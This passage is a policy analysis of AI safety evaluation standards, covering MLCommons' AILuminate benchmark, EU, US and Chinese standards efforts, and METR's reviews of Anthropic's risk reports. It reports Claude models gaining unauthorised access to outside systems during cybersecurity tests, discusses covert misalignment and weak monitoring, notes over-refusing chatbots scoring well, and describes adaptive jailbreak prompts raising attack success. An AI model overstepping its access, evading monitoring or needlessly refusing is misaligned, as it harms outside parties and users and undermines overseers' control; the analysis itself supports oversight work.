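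*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the MLCommons benchmark. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, privacy and unqualified professional advice. For each category, outside suppliers wrote 1,000 secret prompts for the official test and another 1,000 for practice. Some prompts imitate a user who simply asks for something harmful, and others imitate one who tries an easy trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

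The chatbot answers each prompt once. Several AI models then judge whether the answer breaks the test's rules, and people check a small share of the verdicts. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise use the same system to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score.

MLCommons calculates the share of answers that break the rules, $S$, and compares it with the share for a reference system:

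$$S^* = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair", and 3 or more earns "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 answers out of 12,000, regardless of the reference.

MLCommons takes the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the test, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. Suppose that score is 2%, and a chatbot breaks the rules in 1.2% of its answers. Its ratio to the reference is 0.6, so it gets "Good". If small open-weight models then improve until the reference is 0.7%, the same chatbot has a ratio of about 1.7 and drops to "Fair". MLCommons wants expectations to rise this way, but as a result, grades from different years aren't comparable.

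MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems, mostly from 2024. Four were rated "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Mistral Large was rated "Fair" by itself and "Good" with a filter on its output, which is useful for buyers to know.

By May 2026 MLCommons had tested 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, and its benchmark had versions in English, French and Chinese. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey of the field, has a section on the benchmark. The working group has included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many universities.

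Sponsors pay for much of this, and MLCommons offered to include their systems in the first published results. Companies can also keep their models out. MLCommons's French results page lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified but were left out of the results because their providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to exclude them. The AILuminate paper's lead author works at NVIDIA.

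MLCommons can't punish a company for ignoring its test, but it controls the use of its trademark. A developer needs an official test before it can publish a grade under that trademark. The developer also mustn't train its chatbot to refuse the test's particular topics, or advertise a grade for a system that differs from the one tested. Penalties for breaking these rules include public corrections and a permanent ban. They matter only to companies whose customers check for them, just as the notes BIPM puts beside a laboratory's entries in its database matter only if the laboratory's customers read them.

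### Does a good grade mean a safe chatbot?

MLCommons doesn't say that it does, and some of the rules show why. A chatbot that gives medical, legal or financial advice passes if it adds a disclaimer, even if the advice looks wrong. A chatbot that refused every request would also do very well. MLCommons accepts in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that such a chatbot is possible but thinks it would be an outlier. That is probably true of commercial products, since few people would pay for one. But a chatbot that refuses many harmless questions could still get a better grade than a more useful one that is just as safe.

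The official test also leaves out skilled attackers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that keeps adapting a prompt to the model under attack. The success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A fixed list of prompts can't adapt, so a "Very Good" grade is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would resist a persistent attacker.

A more technical problem is that the AI jury makes errors, which Ghosh and colleagues believe are the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. They tuned the jury to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly marks many acceptable ones as harmful. They argue that this affects the grades much less than the scores, because the jury makes the same mistakes when it evaluates the reference system.

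The jury's mistakes only partly cancel out. Suppose a chatbot actually breaks the rules in 1% of its answers and the reference system in 2%. The ratio is 0.5, which earns "Very Good". If the jury wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable answers, the measured rates become about 2% and 3%, so the ratio rises to 0.67 and the grade falls to "Good". With the same jury, even a perfectly safe chatbot would have a measured violation rate of 1%, ten times the limit for "Excellent".

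MLCommons replies that the test has enough prompts to limit the effect of wrong verdicts. More prompts help with random mistakes, which tend to average out, but not when the jury is biased in one direction.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) assessed 26 popular benchmarks, including AILuminate. They listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relied on it, and gave each benchmark credit for its precautions. All 26 carried significant risk in at least one respect, but AILuminate earned credit for keeping its jury secret and for not letting developers run the official test whenever they liked.

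Several of these critics had worked on AILuminate, so they knew it well but weren't outsiders. Their scores also depend on judgement. When five of them separately scored another benchmark, they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.53).

Companies may not use published safety benchmarks. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of such benchmarks. Those in industry described safety evaluations that relied on deliberate attacks, records of use and feedback from users rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Another had published a benchmark and didn't know whether anyone had adopted it. Five people is a very small sample, and the study wasn't about AILuminate in particular.

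### Laws that need tests but don't name them

A law could create demand for published benchmarks, which they otherwise lack. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) observes that the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and China's rules on generative AI all increase the need for safety evidence, but none of them requires a specific benchmark.

The EU offers companies the clearest reward for following a standard. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. These standards are voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to show that its method is good enough, which can be expensive.

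The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, for AI standards by April 2025. Both are private associations with no power to make law, but after they missed the deadline, the Commission gave the lack of standards as a main reason for proposing to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The Act leaves a wider gap for the most powerful general-purpose models. It requires developers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name any. A scientific body could write such protocols, but they would give companies the legal presumption only if a European standards body adopted them and the Commission accepted the result.

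According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law resembles those of California and New York, under which each developer publishes its own safety framework. An auditor can use such a framework to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but needs an outside standard to judge whether they were good tests. AI auditors have no such standard for dangerous capabilities, whereas American accountants have one for company accounts, in rules written by a private board and recognised by the federal financial regulator.

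The White House has asked for auditors even sooner. Under the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Internal controls usually cover matters such as who must approve a release and who can stop it. Unless the standards go further, the auditors will still need a way to judge the companies' safety tests.

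### Buyers and insurers

Buyers can require a test without waiting for a legislature. MLCommons hopes they will, and it plans a simple risk label for non-specialists who choose AI products. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm back the programme. Its test, AILuminate, already exists, but it may not measure what buyers need to know. A hospital choosing a medical chatbot would learn from AILuminate whether the chatbot adds disclaimers, but not whether its advice is correct.

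The buyer would also bear the risk. MLCommons's terms of use provide no warranty for its AILuminate benchmark, and its guidance advises against relying on the benchmark alone. A scientific body could help by checking whether products with better grades cause fewer problems for the organisations that buy them.

Insurers have a stronger reason to care about validity, because they pay when a product they insure does harm. In 1894 American fire insurers funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment and set private safety standards for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has begun a similar arrangement for AI agents. It wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, and links insurance to audits against that standard.

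However, an insurer can't set a price from a pass or fail alone. It has to know how much more often a low-scoring system leads to a claim than a high-scoring one. That takes records of harm as well as figures on use, which AI incident databases mostly lack. Without this data, an insurer can charge a high price to be safe or exclude AI from the policy, and neither choice does much to improve testing. Insurers also hold claims data that they could share with a scientific body, though they may not want to help their competitors.

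### A European task force

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standing group of experts to fill the gap that the EU's law leaves. The group would publish standards for evaluating general-purpose AI and update them about once a year. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations, including those by developers and the EU's AI Office. Its standards would promote four qualities, which AILuminate shows are hard to achieve together.

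| Criterion | Meaning | AILuminate's position |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is correct for the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method | Errors by the AI jury can change a grade |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | It uses single, artificial prompts and no expert attackers |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Outsiders can't repeat the official test |
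| Portability | Other organisations can easily run the test | Anyone can run a small demonstration version with open-source software |

Paskov and colleagues count keeping questions out of training data as part of internal validity, but doing so conflicts with reproducibility. They propose releasing data and code securely, which might mean giving the questions to a few approved evaluators. These evaluators could then check each other's results, but the public would have to trust them.

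The task force would not be nongovernmental. Paskov and colleagues considered placing it in either a scientific panel or an advisory forum, both created by the AI Act. The panel's members have to be independent of AI companies, while the forum can include people from industry. Academics and campaigners could serve in either, but the task force would get its authority and much of its influence from the EU. In this respect it would be more like BIPM than IUPAC.

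The proposed duties also omit the metrology system's most useful practice, which is comparing different participants' measurements of the same thing. The task force would audit evaluators' methods and results, but it would not have several evaluators measure the same model. It could therefore approve two evaluators without finding out whether they would get the same answer. Adding a joint comparison to the approval process would fix this fairly cheaply, at least for open-weight models.

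Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the task force might not pay enough to attract good people, or might become too bureaucratic to keep up. Its rules could discourage new evaluators from entering a field that is short of them. Companies and governments might also relax because a standard existed, even if it did little to reduce the danger. This last problem would be hard to detect because nobody has a good way to measure how much safety a standard adds.

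### Three years for a standard

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Leading developers release new models every few months, and ITU notes that models now update weekly, so an annual certificate soon goes out of date. Under AILuminate's rules, any change that affects how a chatbot answers, including a new instruction from its developer, makes it a different system for testing purposes, so a chatbot that changed every week would have 52 versions between annual audits.

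Testing methods go out of date more slowly than test questions. ISO published its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Models have become far more capable since then, but companies can still use the standard because it doesn't depend on what models can do. A rule that testers must state their uncertainty, or must not adjust their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, should last just as well. Metrologists still use the guide to measurement uncertainty that ISO first published in 1993.

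But some methods also become outdated quickly. Grading a chatbot's reply to a single prompt was a reasonable way to test the products of 2023, but it is a poor way to test an agent that works for hours with access to someone's email, even with new questions. Although MLCommons is nongovernmental and free of ISO's voting rules, its work on agent testing hasn't been quick. It promised to announce a timetable for testing agents in 2025, and in May 2026 a group was still developing the standard.

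An ISO standard could set lasting rules on uncertainty, record-keeping and reporting, and refer to a set of tests that another body updates several times a year. ISO already relies on another body in its natural gas standard, which uses atomic weights from IUPAC's commission. Its drafting rules also allow "undated" references, which automatically refer to the latest edition of the cited document.

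Updating the tests could change who passes. AILuminate's grades already change when its reference system changes, and MLCommons describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety. If a regulator made "Good" a legal requirement, the legal threshold would depend on the two best small open-weight models available. A product that hadn't changed could then fail because another company had released a safer model.

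## Can those who set the standards stay independent of the companies they test?

Only the developer can give testers access to a model it hasn't released, the records of how it trained that model, or the logs of what the model does inside the company. But testers can download an open-weight model and examine it without the developer's permission, much as any laboratory with a good enough balance can check a kilogram weight without asking its maker.

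A company can therefore decide what its testers see, and it may also pay them. A body that only wrote standards could keep more distance, since its members could agree on how to state uncertainty without entering a company's offices. But a good standard for controlling advanced AI may require inside knowledge. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks the most urgent job is to produce far more evidence about what companies do and how well it works, because their present claims are too vague to verify.

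### What each kind of access can show

| What the tester gets | Claims it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the product answers particular prompts with its safeguards on | What the model can do without them |
| Early use of the model through an API, a software connection to the company's servers | The model can do at least the tasks it completes | The limit of its abilities, and how the company trained it and uses it |
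| The company's internal risk report | The evidence, if accurate, does or doesn't support the company's conclusion | Whether the company left something out or misread it |
| Access like an employee's | The company's account does or doesn't match its records and systems | Anything that the records and current methods fail to reveal |

In June 2026 METR (2026) described testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API before its release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but it had too few hard tasks ready to find one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

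Company records can reveal things that no API test would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, led it to notice a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

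A tester with an employee's access may still be the only one who ever makes a particular measurement. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require the model's parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Developers of closed models rarely share them, so a second laboratory often can't check the first one's results.

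### What the companies offered in 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about an industry body.

The same month, several company heads called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with broad access to its systems. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes, the team's six members use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Shortly before the announcement, Anthropic had signed the White House accord that commits companies to hire outside auditors.

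By then, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomes posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX, and sets out five conditions. Anthropic's arrangement meets some of these conditions better than others.

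| The letter's condition | Anthropic's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part and can publish their disagreements | METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are evaluators, and Hugging Face is in early talks |
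| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only to protect critical interests such as security and intellectual property | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but decides which material it may redact |
| Companies don't retaliate, and funding survives an unflattering report | Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding and independence |
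| Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees | METR's team has access like that of Anthropic's risk assessors |

Accenture is an awkward choice under the first condition. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its business clients, and a consultancy that earns money from a model has a reason not to find serious faults in it.

Some of the letter's signatories also have an interest in companies accepting its demands, because their organisations could get more work. They include the heads of Transluce and Artificial Analysis, which evaluate AI, and a co-founder of the insurance company behind AIUC-1. But the letter's conditions on independence and transparency would also restrict evaluators, for example by barring them from other significant business with the companies they assess.

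The letter also cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations that METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun using. AEF-1 is a small example of a standard that a nongovernmental body can write now, because it covers how testers work and doesn't require agreement on how to measure danger.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models from February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

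Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Two others are that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

Three METR researchers examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered METR employee-like access, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't check it against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did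 neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

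Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. This is good evidence for giving outsiders access. METR was able to publish its general impression, but without the examples, readers still can't judge for themselves how weak the monitoring was.

METR was also not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This limits how much its agreement should reassure anyone. Let $h$ be the chance, before a review, that the risk is high, and $d$ the chance that the review would detect a high risk. If the review never raises a false alarm, the chance that the risk is high after a reassuring review is

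$$P = \frac{h(1-d)}{1-hd}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A reassuring review cuts that chance to about 1% if its methods would detect 90% of high risks, but only to about 7% if they would detect 30%. These numbers are invented, and METR didn't estimate its own detection rate. But they show that a reassuring review by an honest and skilled evaluator can be weak evidence if the methods are poor.

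The reassurance also goes out of date quickly. The time horizons METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months, and if the risk is called low mainly because capabilities are limited, each new model needs a new assessment. METR published a second review, about automated research, on 5 November, but it covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Time horizons could have doubled about once in between.

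### Better access, less published evidence

METR had much better access for that second review, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

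Better access for evaluators can't solve the problem that companies set their own thresholds. Anthropic writes the safety policy that contains its thresholds, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. An evaluator can tell the public that a model may have crossed a company's threshold, but the company can still change that threshold.

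The same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

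Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, which relied only on a company report, but removed a great deal from an assessment in which the evaluator had high access. When an evaluator sees more confidential information, there is more to redact from its report, so better access can leave the public more dependent on the evaluator's judgement. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes this dependence worse.

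Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect its business, but they may also protect the public, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help less careful companies. Even the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows redactions for intellectual property.

Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If METR reported only that a risk was low, outsiders couldn't tell a careful investigation from one that favored the company. But her own team couldn't publish everything when METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR described its methods but not the prompts or code it had used.

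Two changes could help without revealing secrets to competitors. A neutral person whom both sides accept could decide which redactions are justified, which Anthropic now decides. A second evaluator could also see the same confidential evidence, reach a conclusion without knowing METR's, and publish whether the two conclusions agreed. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would have two independent judgements of it, somewhat like the results of two laboratories in a key comparison.

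### Is METR independent enough?

The writer SE Gyges thinks those who set the standards cannot stay independent of the companies they test. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes rules like those for financial auditors would probably force METR to stop assessing Anthropic.

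METR's published record is the best evidence that they can. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low". METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise its report. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

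This is evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public and that Anthropic will put up with it. But neither has yet faced a harder test, such as a finding that would delay a profitable model. None of METR's findings obliged Anthropic to do anything. METR has six people in a company that recently searched 481 million transcripts, so it will probably have to rely on AI tools and Anthropic's staff to work out where to look.

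Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners have legal powers and work for a regulator, so a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their conclusions.

### Who should pay the evaluators and choose them?

The most developed alternative would take both decisions away from the company. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, oversee them, and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support it.

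They write that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or by evaluators the companies chose. That is an exaggeration, since CAISI chose to test Kimi K3 and Gray Swan tests dozens of models. But it is much closer to the truth for unreleased models, which testers need an invitation to test.

Pollution auditing offers good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Inspectors also repeated some of these auditors' measurements. The auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

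The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The repeated measurements would be the hardest to copy in AI evaluation. An inspector can return to a chimney with another instrument, but checking an evaluator's work may require the same confidential access and the same version of the model.

Pooled funding would remove an obvious conflict of interest, because no single company could punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. This protection would be weaker if companies could leave the pool after a bad result. The companies might also share an interest in undemanding tests, which pooling their money wouldn't change. Some of the support that evaluators receive isn't money. According to METR's website, AI companies have given it access and tokens, which let it use models they normally charge for. A pool could pay for the tokens, but it couldn't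 buy access to an unreleased model that the developer wanted to keep private.

Financial conflicts of interest will matter more once the public can buy shares in the tested companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has filed with the US financial regulator to go public. Once its shares trade, an evaluator's report could move the price, and rules against evaluators holding shares would also have to cover how their staff use early knowledge of the findings.

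Assigning evaluators would stop a company from choosing a friendly one. But a company might give an unfamiliar evaluator less help than it gives METR, which has built up trust over several reviews. The clearinghouse would need to define a minimum level of access and publish the names of companies that refused to grant it. Assigned evaluators would also need time to learn how each company works, so assigning a new one for every model would waste much of their effort. Keeping each evaluator at a company for several years before assigning a different one would be a reasonable compromise.

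A smaller step is to let someone other than the company's managers request a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, could fill this role. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but hadn't.

Accreditation would deal with the separate problem of incompetent auditors. An accreditor could ask applicants to test the same open-weight model and reject those who missed abilities that others found. This would work for tests of capability, but it wouldn't show whether an applicant could judge an argument about misalignment, where even METR doubts its own methods. Strict requirements set too early might reward good paperwork and exclude researchers trying to develop better methods.

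A clearinghouse under direct government oversight would also have to withstand political pressure. Even if it were independent of AI companies, it would depend on a government whose aims can change after an election. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They want Congress to make sure that agencies can still oversee private auditors, but a president who could pressure other agencies might also pressure the clearinghouse.

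### Should the industry run its own standards body?

The companies know their own systems best. Their staff know how they trained a model, which safeguards failed, and which tests have become too easy for it. Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October, and METR published its first results three weeks later, while an ISO standard usually takes about three years.

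An industry body could in principle let companies share details that they wouldn't publish, but Cotra says people have already tried to set up private sharing of evidence between companies and found it very hard. Sharing detailed information privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult, so researchers at one company often learn about another's safety work from its public reports.

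The case against an industry body is that its members would be writing rules for themselves. Company employees stand to gain from faster progress, while outsiders would bear much of the harm if it went wrong. Cotra therefore expects standards that outsiders help write to balance safety and speed differently. Members could also choose tests that they already pass or that small competitors can't afford. If the discussions were confidential, outsiders would have trouble telling a self-serving choice from a sound technical one.

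FINRA, a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, partly avoids these problems because it has government backing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it, and most firms that sell securities to the American public have to join. FINRA can demand members' records and expel them from the industry. An AI body with the same private membership but no legal powers would have to rely on companies to hand over evidence against themselves, and a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

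A voluntary body could still use the industry's knowledge without giving it control. Companies could supply data, propose tests and comment in public on drafts, while people with no stake in those companies voted on the methods and thresholds. CODATA's members sometimes judge their own measurements, but outsiders can check their work. The public can't check conclusions that rest on the evidence Anthropic redacted in November, which is a good reason not to give AI companies a vote on whether their own models pass.

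## Would rival states accept the same AI evaluation standard?

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November report because competitors could have used it. Governments have similar reasons to keep evaluations from each other, and they also worry that a rival's army or intelligence service might use them. A worldwide standard would need both the United States and China to take part, because their companies make the most capable models, but China is not a member of the government testing network.

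### What would a rival learn?

Rival states could standardize some parts of an evaluation while revealing almost no sensitive information. If American and Chinese testers both reported confidence intervals, stated their token limits and used the same definition of "jailbreak", neither side would learn how to build a weapon or how good the other's unreleased models were.

| Part of an evaluation | What a rival could learn | Would a government share it? |
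|---|---|---|
| Terms, statistical methods and report formats | Very little | Yes |
| Scores on an open-weight model with an agreed set-up | How carefully the tester works | Probably |
| The tester's best prompts and tools | How to get more out of a model, including for attacks | Perhaps with allies |
| Questions on weapons or cyberattack | Which obstacles matter and which software flaws the tester knows about | Rarely |
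| Results on unreleased models | How far ahead or behind a country is | Hardly ever |

When CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, it gave the model software vulnerabilities to exploit. If a government's test includes vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet, anyone who gets the test also gets those vulnerabilities. Biology tests are sensitive because the questions show which laboratory steps experts expect to stop a beginner, and the marking guide explains how to get past them.

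A joint test on an open-weight model could reveal how skilled each side is at eliciting the model's capabilities, because the score depends partly on that skill, even though both sides can download the model. A state laboratory that could get far more out of the model than anyone else might want to hide this, and could deliberately submit a mediocre score. Rivals would therefore do better to compare results from one fixed set-up than to compete for the highest score.

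They could also compare secret tests without exchanging the questions. Suppose each country has a private hacking test and runs it on the same three open-weight models:

| Model | American test (%) | Chinese test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 33 |
| B | 50 | 67 |
| C | 80 | 89 |

If $p$ is a model's success rate on the American test and $q$ its rate on the Chinese one, these invented results fit

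$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 2 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Every model's odds of success are twice as high on the Chinese test, so that test is easier by a constant amount. If a fourth model scored 60% on the American test, both sides would expect it to score about 75% on the Chinese one. A very different score would suggest that the tests measured different skills, or that the developer had trained the model on material similar to one of the tests.

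Real results would be messier than this, and each side would have to trust the scores the other reported. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions in advance would show that nobody had changed them afterwards, but not that each side had reported its scores honestly.

China also has more to gain from cooperating than the United States does. Chinese companies release the parameters of many of their best models, so CAISI can test those without permission, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models.

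### China's plan for AI metrology

In late May 2026, China's market regulator, SAMR, and its economic planning agency released a national guideline on AI metrology, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026). The Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) reported in *两部门发文围绕六大部分系统布局,聚焦人工智能测量问题* (2026) that the guideline responds to unclear measurement parameters, inconsistent methods and results that are hard to trace. Western critics of AI testing make much the same complaints.

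The aim is to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable", Tang explained in *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (2026), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily. China plans to build datasets of the highest metrological quality, standard reference datasets and test datasets. It also plans to develop measuring devices for AI with Chinese intellectual property and study how to monitor what happens inside AI systems. The work covers 14 sectors, including manufacturing, health care and transport. SAMR plans to set up research centres and run pilot projects next.

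The kinds of dataset resemble the chain of calibrations behind a factory's pressure gauge, except that every instrument in that chain measures pressure. Two sets of questions may measure different things, so calibrating one against the other makes sense only if testers run both on the same models and find a stable relationship between the results, as in the example above.

Tang's examples are mostly about whether products work, such as whether a diagnostic algorithm is reliable. That kind of reliability has little to do with whether a model would help someone make a virus.

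Other Chinese bodies deal more directly with safety. The national cybersecurity committee, TC260, published guidelines on AI ethics and safety in May 2026, according to SESEC (2026), a project that monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies. The guidelines are principles for companies, regulators and testers rather than a test. China's counterpart to ISO's SC 42 published three voluntary standards for large AI models in December 2025, including one on metrics and test methods. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together existing research institutes and represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes.

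### A common system or a parallel one?

There is good evidence that China wants its own system. At the Chinese AI committee's meeting in December 2025, Yang Lei, of the institute that runs the committee, said China used to depend on foreign chips, models and test methods but was now moving to a "closed-loop" industry that would supply them all at home (SESEC, *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42*, 2025). Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the three standards for large models, and it worked on only two of them.

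Chinese and international standards could diverge even when the same people write both. China leads an ISO project on the risks of generative AI, and experts from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud contribute to it. The same experts drafted China's national standard on the subject, using ISO's framework. But they expected to change the technical specifications so much that the Chinese standard wouldn't count as an adoption of ISO's, even a modified one. Many experts at the meeting wanted China to publish its standard before ISO did.

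China is also working hard on international standards. SESEC counted more than 100 Chinese experts in SC 42, where they had led six published standards and were leading five more. SESEC (2025) reported that the Chinese committee plans to turn national standards into international ones. SAMR's priorities for 2026 include a larger role in international mutual recognition of measurements, according to SESEC's *SAMR Sets 53 Metrology Work Priorities in 2026 to Strengthen National Quality*.

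China is also promoting its AI standards directly to other countries. It has published 15 national AI standards in foreign languages, including English, Khmer and Lao, and is preparing 78 for translation into 12 languages, according to *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (Economic Daily [经济日报], 2026). China also has joint projects on AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and a memorandum with Russia. If these countries adopt Chinese tests while American allies use their own, there could be two groups of countries, each able to compare results only among its own members.

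In the same article, Yang's colleague Fan Kefeng says that EU bodies have adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality as a technical reference for assessing AI. Fan has an interest in presenting this as a success, and a technical reference has less legal force than a harmonised standard, which gives companies that follow it a presumption that they comply with the law. The standard had also gone through ISO, so the EU bodies were using an international standard developed under Chinese leadership, which is easier to accept than a Chinese national one.

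China can have its own reference datasets and devices and still belong to a common system, just as large metrology institutes keep their own standards and then compare them. Two laboratories that realise the kilogram correctly will agree even without any contact, because they are measuring the same physical quantity. But two countries that write their own questions about hacking have no such reason to get the same scores. Without deliberate comparisons, China's system would probably share much of the world's vocabulary but produce results that nobody else could use.

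### What the United States opposes

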